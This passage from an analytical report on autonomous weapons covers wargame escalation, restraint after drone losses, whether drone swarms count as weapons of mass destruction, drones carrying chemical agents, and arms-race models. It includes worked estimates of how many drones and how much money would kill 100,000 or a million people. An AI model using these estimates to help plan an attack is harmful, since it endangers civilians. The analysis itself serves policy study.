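RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The moves in the Japanese account suggest that misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The AI's blockade confused the other side, and the two sides disagreed about how serious it was to destroy a machine. People still decided to sink the submarine and attack the fleets. The fully automatic missile defences caused no incident when the ships exercised near the islands.

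Judging by the game, the risk of escalation also depends on whether armed forces use people or machines to make decisions and to fight. RAND expects the least escalation when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, since people have time to think and fewer of them die. It expects the most when machines make decisions for crewed ships, because an attack could come quickly and kill many people. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But caution put Japan and the United States at a disadvantage, as China kept the initiative while they reacted.

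A single game cannot show how likely any of this is. Other players might have ignored the blockade or spared the submarine. People also had to imagine what the AI systems would do, so the game is better evidence about how people react to confusing machines than about how those machines would behave. But people at least made the final choices, unlike in the games between language models described earlier.

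### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

Autonomous weapons might also make some crises safer, because a government that loses only a machine has no deaths to respond to. In *U.S.-China Tensions and How Unmanned Military Craft Raise the Risk of War*, the maritime security centre CIMSEC quotes a saying among space policy experts that "satellites have no mothers". Sinking a destroyer and killing part of its crew would almost certainly bring a military response, while an American president might choose not to retaliate immediately for the loss of an expensive satellite.

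In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would have found that argument much harder to make if a crew had died.

Experiments support the same idea. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through similar crises and varied whether the enemy shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. The players responded with more restraint when it was a drone, and a survey experiment found a similar pattern. Because he kept the crisis otherwise the same, this is better evidence about the effect of losing a drone than the single RAND game. The difference might be even larger in a real crisis, where leaders face voters and grieving families.

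Restraint after a loss can encourage more attacks. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* argues that uncrewed systems give governments new ways to escalate deliberately and may make them more willing to do so. It also warns that states have not settled how serious an attack on an uncrewed system is. When China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, it called the drone a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful. Altmann and Sauer likewise expect governments to use force more readily when they can send cheap machines, particularly if swarms are hard to defend against.

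The overall risk of a wider war depends on how many incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. Suppose that shooting down a crewed aircraft has a 5% chance of starting a wider war and shooting down a drone has a 1% chance. If using drones leads to ten such incidents instead of one, the total risk rises from 5% to about 10%. If it leads to three, the total risk falls to about 3%. Lin-Greenberg's experiments provide evidence about the risk from each incident, but they do not establish how many more incidents there would be.

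An uncrewed weapon has the calming effect whether or not it is autonomous. A remotely piloted drone, for example, has no crew on board but leaves a person to decide whether to fire.

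## Whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Some researchers argue that a large enough swarm of autonomous drones could kill as many people as a nuclear or chemical weapon, so governments should treat it as a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). The dispute is partly about what the term means and partly about how many people a swarm could kill. Drone production has grown enormously since the best-known estimates appeared in 2020 and 2022.

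### Definitions by type and by effect

Governments have never agreed on one definition of "weapon of mass destruction". *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) cites a count of 20 definitions within the US government alone. Most list nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some of these add radiological weapons (which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion) or high explosives. Others define the term by effect and cover anything that can kill or destroy on a large scale.

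A definition that lists specific weapons is easy to apply, but it doesn't explain why those weapons are included, so it can't be used to decide whether a new one should be. A definition based on effects is too broad. Terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001, yet airliners are not normally classed as WMDs.

An early United Nations definition combines the two approaches. It names atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, then adds any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect". The definition came from the Commission for Conventional Armaments in 1948, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) states. Kallenborn mistakenly writes that the General Assembly passed it in 1946, probably because the Assembly called that year for the elimination of weapons "adaptable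 to mass destruction", though it did not define them.

A drone swarm with ordinary explosives could qualify as a WMD only as a future weapon of comparable effect, and the definition does not make clear which weapon's effect is the standard. The atomic bomb killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima, but a chemical or biological poison can be used to kill one person, as when a ricin pellet killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov in London in 1978. Kallenborn points out that every handgun would be a WMD if a weapon only had to match the ricin pellet.

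Diplomats have left the question of new types of WMD unresolved for decades. It is still on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament (2025), a negotiating forum in Geneva. In 2020, only Israel, Ukraine and the United States voted against a draft resolution on prohibiting such weapons, according to a report to the UN General Assembly.

### Kallenborn's argument

Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher who studies drones and WMD, tried to avoid the quarrel over definitions by asking why governments treat WMD as a separate category. He found three reasons: WMD can kill very many people, they cannot spare civilians, and they do harm by unusual means such as disease or radiation.

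Drones kill with ordinary bullets and explosives, so they do not fit the last reason. Kallenborn concludes that swarms in general are not WMD. He makes an exception for armed swarms that both move and choose targets by themselves, because they can kill many people and cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. If people approve the targets, he sees no moral difference between a swarm and any other long-range weapon. The abstract of Kallenborn's later handbook chapter, *Swarming Drones*, calls drone swarms new WMD without this restriction, but his argument supports only the narrower claim.

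#### Killing many people

Kallenborn reasons that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass killing because its owner can always add more drones. His article from the same year, *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, suggests a rough minimum of 1,000 drones, each with as much explosive as a hand grenade. He admits that this minimum is arbitrary and asks for better modelling.

However, an army can also add more artillery. In March 1945, American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with incendiary bombs, which are not generally classed as WMD. That raid took around 300 aircraft and thousands of airmen, whereas autonomous drones might need only a few people to launch them. Anthony Aguirre defines a WMD as a weapon with which one person could kill many without an army, and this captures the difference better than Kallenborn's definition.

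#### Telling civilians from soldiers

Kallenborn gives the example of software that might mistake a farmer with a rake for a soldier with a rifle. Even if the software recognized a rifle perfectly, that would not show that the person carrying it was a lawful target. In 2020 he expected the problem to last for the near future. He quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who had said in 2012 that machines might achieve some limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within 50 years.

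That forecast now looks much too cautious. Fourteen years later, in a Swedish demonstration in 2026, a drone picked out an armoured engineering vehicle, which shows limited discrimination in narrow circumstances. Picking out people who are fighting is much harder, partly because there may be so few of them in a crowd.

Suppose 1,000 fighters are hiding in a town of 100,000 people, and software recognises 99% of the fighters but mistakes 1% of the civilians for fighters. It would mark 990 fighters and 990 civilians, so half its victims would be civilians. If better software mistook only 1 civilian in 10,000, it would mark about 10 civilians. On a stretch of front with 1,000 soldiers and 10 civilians, even the less accurate software would probably mark no civilians.

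Whether a swarm is indiscriminate depends on where an army uses it as well as on its software. Kallenborn partly accepts this. In his view, South Korea can trust an automatic gun in the demilitarised zone because almost no civilians go there and the gun cannot move. He worries more about mobile weapons, such as a gun turret on wheels that rolls into an Antarctic research station.

His definition also has the odd consequence that the same swarm would stop being a WMD if its recognition improved enough, though it could kill just as many people. A government that wanted to murder a minority would find the improved version more useful. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre expects drones to become better at telling people apart and still counts them as WMD. He compares them to a germ that infects only people with certain genes, which most people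 would surely still call a biological weapon. Aguirre's argument is stronger, because choosing victims carefully does not reduce the number killed.

### What the label would change

The Seabed Treaty bans placing WMD on the ocean floor, and the Outer Space Treaty bans placing them in orbit or on other celestial bodies. Neither treaty defines WMD. If autonomous swarms counted as WMD, states could not station them in these places. Kallenborn also mentions START, an arms treaty between Washington and Moscow with similar wording, but it expired in 2009.

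None of these treaties would stop a state from building a swarm or sending one over a city. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires governments to keep WMD away from terrorists, but it names nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so Kallenborn thinks the Council might have to update it to cover swarms.

He also expects the label to matter politically. In a 2012 Washington Post poll, 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria's civil war. Support rose to 63% if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people, and to 70% if it lost control of them. But the pollsters asked about chemical weapons by name, so the results are weak evidence of how Americans would react to drones labelled weapons of mass destruction.

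### Aguirre's estimate and the reply

Aguirre's 2020 cost estimate starts from "slaughterbots", the tiny killer drones in the Future of Life Institute's campaign films. He assumes that each drone costs $100 and that half of them kill someone. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, costing $20 million. He doubles this to cover delivery, for a total of $40 million, or $400 per death.

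Maas and colleagues compared that with their threshold of a million deaths, which is ten times higher. In 2022, they doubted that anyone could soon obtain enough drones. They thought very small drones would lack the power and range to do much more than reconnaissance. For larger ones, they relied on a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence information company, that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones and more than 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade.

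Maas and colleagues accept that a million deaths could become possible if the whole consumer drone industry, which sold about 5 million drones in 2020, switched to weapons. They also cite Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to human survival and thinks drones might have to cost less than $1 each before they could cause a global catastrophe.

### The sum with figures from the war in Ukraine

The forecast of 2,000 attack drones proved wrong within a few years. Jane's was probably counting large, reusable aircraft. The drones that now cause most of the deaths in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small single-use aircraft that a pilot steers by live video.

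Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts Ukraine's drone output of all types at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. In 2025, Ukraine made 2,000 drones about every four and a half hours. The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year.

Figures for 2026 vary because some describe plans, some capacity and some deliveries:

- In April the defence ministry was aiming for more than 7 million drones, as Wall (2026), in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*, reported.
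- In July President Zelensky gave a rate of 10 million a year and a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*.
- A soldier and former member of parliament estimated 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone for the year, in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

A country may be able to make many more drones than it does. In June 2025, Janes reported that Zelensky had said Ukraine could make about 8 million drones a year but lacked the money.

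Delivery figures make a total of around 10 million drones believable. The defence ministry's purchasing agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, according to *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025). By October 2026, its drone deliveries were running at almost 3.7 times the previous year's level, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). Multiplying the two gives nearly 9 million, though the counts may not cover the same types of drone.

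Ukraine's General Staff says Russia plans to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026). This is an estimate by Russia's enemy, which has a reason to stress the threat when it asks for aid. China publishes no comparable total for military drones, but it could probably make more than either Russia or Ukraine, because its companies make most of the world's consumer drones and both armies have relied heavily on Chinese parts.

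*Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) describes a drone that cost four times the price Aguirre assumed. FPV drones also succeed less often than he assumed. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

If each drone that reaches its target kills one person, then

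drones needed = deaths ÷ hit rate.

The table doubles the price of the drones to cover delivery, as Aguirre does, and assumes that Ukraine makes 10 million a year.

| Deaths | Hit rate | Price per drone | Drones needed | Cost with delivery | Time for Ukraine to make them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (Aguirre) | 50% | $100 | 200,000 | $40 million | 7 days |
| 100,000 | 40% | $400 | 250,000 | $200 million | 9 days |
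| 100,000 | 20% | $400 | 500,000 | $400 million | 18 days |
| 1 million | 40% | $400 | 2.5 million | $2 billion | 3 months |
| 1 million | 20% | $400 | 5 million | $4 billion | 6 months |

Killing 100,000 people with drones would cost 5 to 10 times Aguirre's estimate, but the drones would still be cheap by military standards. The production limit that Maas and colleagues relied on no longer exists.

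However, the table probably overstates how deadly the drones are, because hits often wound people or damage vehicles without killing anyone. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) attributes more than 60% of Russian losses in 2025 to FPV drones, and Ukraine claims that about 400,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded that year. If the 60% applies to soldiers, about 3 million drones killed or wounded 240,000 of them, about one for every 12 drones. If a quarter of those soldiers died, each death took about 50 drones. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would take 5 million drones, and a million deaths would take 50 million, which is five years of Ukrainian output.

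Soldiers at the front are scattered, dug in and watching the sky, and many of the drones were aimed at equipment. Civilians caught in the open would be easier to kill, so the true number for an attack on a city is probably somewhere between these two estimates. By either estimate, Ukraine or Russia could make enough drones in a year to kill 100,000 people. They could make enough to kill a million in that time only under assumptions closer to those in the table.

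### From the factory to a mass killing

#### Autonomy and cooperation

Pilots steer nearly all of these FPV drones. The TechRadar article *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) quotes Ukraine's then defence minister as saying drones had struck more than 800,000 verified targets that year, but those strikes took months and a great many pilots. An attacker without pilots would need drones that find people by themselves. A minicomputer like the one in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia costs a few hundred dollars, which could almost double the price of each aircraft, although a simpler chip might be enough.

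Mass-produced drones are a swarm only if they communicate and coordinate. Without communication, several would often attack the same person. If 100,000 drones each chose a target at random among 100,000 people, and every attack succeeded, about 37% of the people would survive because no drone had picked them. Cooperation would reduce this duplication, but the largest tests that Kallenborn mentions involved 103 drones in the United States and about 1,000 in China. Nobody has shown that 250,000 drones can coordinate, let alone while an enemy jams their radios.

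#### Launching and range

Aguirre thinks the drones needed to kill 100,000 people could fit in one 40-foot shipping container. That container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each of his 200,000 drones would have to be no bigger than a drinks can. FPV drones are larger, and if each took up 10 litres when packed, 250,000 of them would fill about 37 containers. Ukraine needed 18 months to smuggle 117 drones into Russia for its attack on the bombers, and 250,000 is more than 2,000 times as many.

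An attacker would also have to launch the drones from within range of the target. Komersant's *Millions of drones for the front line* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian deputy defence minister who says that drones have created a strike zone up to 20 km deep, which Ukraine hopes to extend to 100 km. A critic who replied to Aguirre's article in 2020 argued that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres. The drones used in the war fly much farther, but each costs more than $100.

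The same critic's point about shelter has proved stronger. Even at rush hour most people are inside buildings or vehicles, and the noise of the first explosions would send others indoors. If 10% of a city of 2 million people were outside when an attack began, and half of them reached shelter, the drones would have to kill all the remaining 100,000 to match Aguirre's figure. Bigger drones could break into buildings, but they would cost more and take up more space.

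#### Defences

Kallenborn lists nets, guns, lasers, microwaves and jammers among the possible defences, and cites an inventory of 537 anti-drone systems on the market. Jamming works poorly against drones that need no radio link, though it could stop them cooperating.

Ukraine also built 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, which its security council describes as more than 60% effective. If each had a 60% chance of stopping one attacker, all 100,000 would stop about 60,000 drones in an attack of 250,000, leaving 190,000. Ukraine makes interceptors partly to stop larger, slower drones, and it could never gather them all in one city. In a surprise attack of this size, taking shelter would save more people than trying to shoot the drones down.

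#### Motive

Kallenborn thinks drone swarms would be effective against crowds and infantry but poor at deterring an enemy, because the enemy might expect to stop them. Large swarms are also noisy and easy to see, and any drones that crash leave clues about who sent them. A state with nuclear weapons has little reason to prefer drones for mass killing. A terrorist group might want them, but it would struggle to buy hundreds of thousands without anyone noticing.

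The more worrying case is a government that has drone factories and wants to kill people in territory it already controls. The obstacles that make a surprise attack on a foreign city so difficult would do little to stop it. It would not need to smuggle the drones, fly them far or finish within an hour, and its victims would probably have no air defences. In Rwanda in 1994, the organisers of the genocide relied on many thousands of people to do the killing. With autonomous drones, a government might not have to persuade so many. Maas and colleagues leave this possibility open.

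### Compared with nuclear weapons

For a country that already has nuclear weapons, drones are a more expensive way to kill 100,000 people than a nuclear missile. Maas and colleagues put the cost of one American Minuteman III missile with three warheads at $48.5 million. Killing 100,000 people with drones would cost about the same at Aguirre's price, and four to eight times as much at the Ukrainian price. Aguirre cites an estimate that a single 100-kiloton warhead would kill 200,000 people in San Francisco.

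A country without nuclear weapons could build a drone swarm more easily than a nuclear weapon, which costs billions of dollars to develop and requires uranium or plutonium. Governments watch those materials closely, while drone parts are widely sold.

Nuclear weapons are also much harder to survive than drone swarms. A missile arrives within about half an hour, defences are unlikely to stop a large attack, and the blast destroys the buildings where people would hide from drones. Kallenborn thinks swarms could match the destruction of Hiroshima or Nagasaki but not that of the largest hydrogen bombs. The American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people. Killing that many with drones, even at a 40% hit rate, would take more than 700 million of them, or about 70 years of Ukraine's output.

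### Drones with chemical, biological or radiological agents

A lethal chemical or biological weapon is a weapon of mass destruction whether or not a drone carries it. The question is whether drones make such weapons easier to use.

Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, a specialist in the spread of weapons of mass destruction, argue in *Drones of Mass Destruction* (War on the Rocks) that swarms could help both defenders and attackers. Defenders could use them to search for hidden stockpiles, detect a chemical or biological agent in the air, map the affected area and help clean it up without risking people. Attackers could deliver an agent more reliably and aim it more precisely. Kallenborn and Bleek think attackers would gain more, partly because chemical and biological attacks are rare and good detectors for small drones may be hard to build.

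Kallenborn and Bleek also worry that drones could weaken the taboo against chemical and biological weapons. States gave up these weapons partly because they were unreliable and harmed bystanders. In 1968, nerve agent from an American test site drifted onto farmland and killed thousands of sheep. The public outcry helped prompt a review that ended the US biological weapons programme. If drones made such weapons more precise, some governments might find them more useful and easier to justify. Kallenborn and Bleek do not predict this, since treaties and public opinion would still be obstacles.

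Armies have already used drones to drop chemicals, though not for mass killing. Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping tear-gas grenades from drones. In November 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported that a grenade shell and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. The laboratory results confirm the substance, but not who used it or whether it came from a drone.

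In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russia was also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and that its drones were dropping chemicals to force soldiers out of cover. The aim was apparently to expose them to ordinary weapons. The Dutch defence minister linked at least three deaths to chemical attacks.

Radiological weapons are less suited to mass killing. Kallenborn says they pose little risk of immediate harm and are better described as weapons of mass disruption. Drones could also attack a chemical plant or nuclear site with ordinary explosives, but a hit does not necessarily cause a disaster. In February 2025 a drone damaged the shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl, and radiation levels outside stayed normal.

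The main reply to Kallenborn and Bleek is that an attacker with drones still has to make or steal a chemical or biological agent, which is probably a greater obstacle for terrorists than delivering it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own laboratories, yet its nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. Its delivery method was crude, however, so the case does not prove that the agent was the only difficulty. The reply is weakest for governments that already have chemical or biological weapons, and these governments would gain most from better delivery.

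## Whether there is an arms race and whether it lowers safety standards

Several countries are buying drones and military software much faster than they did five years ago. That is an arms race only if they are buying in response to each other. A country might also buy drones because they have become cheap and useful, whatever its rivals do. An arms race would not necessarily make weapons less safe, since a country could race and still test everything it builds.

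### The security dilemma

An arms race can start without anyone wanting a war. One state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour, unsure of its motive, arms too, and the first state then feels less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, who wrote the best-known account of it in 1978, argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones.

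Autonomous weapons make that second problem worse, because a loitering munition can help defend a coast or invade one. Software is even harder to judge, because a satellite can photograph a new warship but not an update that lets existing drones choose their own targets. A cautious government might assume that its rival has already installed such an update.

The United States and China each blame the other for their competition. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told senators that the United States wanted to deter China without dominating it, and pointed to China's "historic military buildup" (Hegseth, 2026, *Statement on the Department of War Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2027*). In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries and greatly increasing its military spending. Even if both governments are sincere, each would still give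 the other a reason to spend more.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, put this idea into equations. If *x* and *y* are two countries' stocks of weapons, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

The left-hand side is the speed at which a country's stock grows. The number *k* measures how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, and *a* measures how much the burden of its own weapons holds it back. The number *g* covers everything that would make a country arm even against an unarmed rival. Richardson had grievances in mind, but the appeal of a useful new technology would have the same effect. He let these numbers differ between the countries, though the result is easier to see when they are equal.

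Suppose that *a* is 2 and *g* is 10 for both countries, and that both start with no weapons. If *k* is 1, the two stocks settle at 10 each, because the rival's weapons and *g* each add 10 to a country's rate of growth and the burden of 20 cancels them. If *k* is 3, each country's reaction outweighs its burden and the stocks grow without limit.

| Time | Each country's stock if *k* = 1 | Each country's stock if *k* = 3 |
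|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 191 |

In general the stocks settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*) if *a* is larger than *k*, and never settle otherwise. A stable competition can still leave both sides heavily armed. With *k* at 1.9, for example, the stocks would settle at 100 each.

The two columns are nearly the same at first, so a year or two of rising budgets is not enough to tell whether a competition will level off. Cheap weapons might also matter in this model. If drones reduced the burden *a* from 2 to 0.9, a reaction of 1 would be enough to cause unlimited growth, even though neither country had become more hostile.

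Richardson found that his equations fitted the spending of Europe's two alliances just before 1914 very well, but many theories can fit a few years of data. The model sets no limit on what a country can afford and assumes that governments never plan ahead. It is useful here mainly for separating two explanations for the same purchases. Countries in an arms race have a high *k*, while those that are merely modernising have a high *g* and would buy much the same weapons if their rivals stopped.

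### The American build-up

The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, was openly a reaction to China. It aimed to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years to offset China's larger forces, but reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Defense One (2026) blames the programme's troubles on the lack of a permanent home and consistent funding. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and gave its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

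That group received $225.9 million for 2026. The administration asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The $75 billion in the title covers all drones and defences against them.

Much of this 240-fold jump comes from a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines "all unmanned efforts", which used to be spread across the armed forces. A fairer comparison is with the $13.4 billion for autonomous systems the year before (DefenseScoop, 2026). The new request is about four times that amount, or three times without the $14.4 billion for defences against drones. The categories may not match exactly, but the increase is still very large.

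Congress may not provide most of this money. Only about $1 billion of the group's funding was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The other $53.6 billion was part of a $350 billion package set out in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Republicans would have to pass that package through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In June a House committee approved $1 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate committee's later bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

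Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported in late November that the $350 billion package was close to failing, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January. Even money that Congress approves can be slow to reach factories. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier reconciliation package almost a year after it passed.

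Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that Hegseth was still seeking about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems in October. Primary Ignition's *Pentagon Drone Production Funding Push Reaches $50B in New Reconciliation* (2026) treats this as an addition to the $53.6 billion, but the two are probably the same money, since the $53.6 billion was already in the reconciliation request. Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying drones.

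Most of this spending is not for autonomous weapons in the strict sense. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* divides the $53.6 billion into purchases of uncrewed systems ($16.9 billion), defences against drones ($14.4 billion), logistics ($13.5 billion), "collaborative autonomy" ($4.5 billion), and institutions and personnel ($4.3 billion). The money for collaborative autonomy, about 8% of the total, is the most likely to pay for software that lets drones work together. A separate programme is meant to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion (roughly $2,900 each), many of which soldiers could steer themselves.

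Swarm Forge, the programme linked to Auterion's test in Florida, brings elite military units together with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI, and then to expand those that work. The armed forces are also reorganising. In April 2026 the general in charge of US forces in Latin America ordered the creation of an Autonomous Warfare Command (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later senators proposed a command for robot warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026).

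### China, Russia, Ukraine and Europe

China raised its official defence budget by 7% in 2026, to about 1.9 trillion yuan (roughly $275 billion). It publishes no figure for autonomous weapons, so outsiders have to rely on speeches, tenders and displays. In 2022 the Communist Party's congress called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. The parade shows what China's leaders want others to see, but not how many of these machines work or how autonomous they are.

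Russia and Ukraine are the most visible example of two sides reacting to each other. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. When one side jams radio links, the other sends drones that trail a fibre-optic cable or can finish an attack by themselves. The first side then puts up nets and builds interceptors. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) finds that the war has cut the time needed to develop such weapons from years to months.

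Even so, Russia budgeted about 12.9 trillion roubles for national defence in 2026, slightly less than the 13.5 trillion it spent in 2025. In Richardson's terms, the burden of its own weapons may have begun to limit its military spending, although it still planned to make more drones.

European governments are responding mainly to Russia. In 2025 the European Union set up a €150 billion loan fund for weapons, with drones among its priorities, and Britain promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems over the life of its parliament. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, the EU also proposed a network of drone defences, to be fully working by the end of 2027. If Jervis is right, these defences should alarm Russia less than the same amount spent on missiles.

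### Scharre's objection to the term

Paul Scharre, whose work on how much damage autonomous weapons could do is a main source of concern about them, thinks the competition in military AI is better described as an ordinary security dilemma than as an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than battleships, so countries cannot count each other's stock of it. He also pointed out that armed forces spent very little on it. Outside estimates at the time put the Pentagon's AI research at about $5 billion a year, less than 1% of its budget.

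The 2027 request would considerably weaken Scharre's spending argument. It included $53.6 billion for drones and, through the reconciliation package, $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Together these are almost 7% of the $1.45 trillion the Pentagon requested. If Congress does not pass the package, about $21 billion of the drone request would remain, roughly 2% of the regular budget, and Scharre's argument would largely hold.

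Share of spending may be a poor measure of this competition, because software costs little to copy. An army whose drones already carry suitable computers could make a million of them autonomous with an update that added very little to its spending.

In 1983 the political scientist Paul Diehl used another test, counting a mutual build-up only when both rivals' military spending had grown by at least 8% a year for three years. China's announced military budget has grown by 7.0% to 7.2% a year since 2023, just below his threshold, though it probably leaves out some military spending. The test also covers whole budgets, so it would miss a country that bought fewer tanks and many more drones.

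American officials say they are racing. Hegseth said potential US adversaries were "running a wartime arms race", according to DefenseScoop. An official who wants money and fewer rules has reason to say so, and many of the purchases might have gone ahead without any rival. Kempkey and colleagues leave open whether governments are racing or modernising at the same time. They are nearly certain that wars like the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI, but much less sure that this leads great powers into a dangerous race.

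The evidence for an arms race is strongest for Russia and Ukraine, though they are already at war and the term usually refers to countries at peace. For the United States and China, "security dilemma" is still the more accurate term. That could change if Congress provided the money, or if China's purchases turned out to rise and fall with America's.

### How a race could reduce safety

Officials who believe they are in a race may cut corners whether or not the belief is correct. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They were thinking of companies or states competing to build very powerful AI, but others have applied the reasoning to weapons. Their model works as follows:

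1. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1.
2. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's product causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone.
4. A number *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At 0 it does not mind at all, and at 1 it would find that as bad as a disaster.

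Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount *Δ*. The other team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*. It prefers this gamble to losing whenever

*s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*) × *s*,

which is the same as *s* > *Δ*/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader therefore cannot choose more safety than *Δ*/*e*.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Once enmity is no greater than the lead, the leader can be completely safe. In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger. Teams can also become more reckless when they know more about each other's capabilities, so openness may not calm a race.

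In the model, the race ends when one side reaches the finish line. Arms competitions seldom have such an endpoint, because the side that falls behind can copy the leader and catch up. Safety work also always slows development in the model, though in practice a test that finds a fault before mass production can save months.

The model's most important assumption is that a disaster harms both sides. An accidental war would largely fit that assumption. But a drone that bombs its own side's trench harms the army that skipped the tests, which gives that army a reason to be careful. A race is therefore more likely to erode protection against accidents that mainly harm other people than against those that harm the army itself.

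### What the Pentagon has changed

The clearest evidence of pressure for speed comes from Hegseth's orders. In an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future". He told senior officers and officials to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

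The same strategy set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not imposed by law. It also sets a target of putting new commercial AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted officials to eliminate "blockers", which could mean faster tests or fewer of them. The strategy covers everything from office chatbots to planning attacks and does not mention the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But the directive is a policy, not a statute, so the board could in principle waive parts of it.

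In June Hegseth put a single manager in charge of most uncrewed systems. According to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the manager directs purchasing, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests and decides when systems are ready for mass production. "Speed of execution is paramount," Hegseth wrote. The manager can also stop a system from reaching troops, and one person with clear responsibility may act faster on a fault than many committees would. But the official who sets the safety standards is also judged on how quickly drones arrive.

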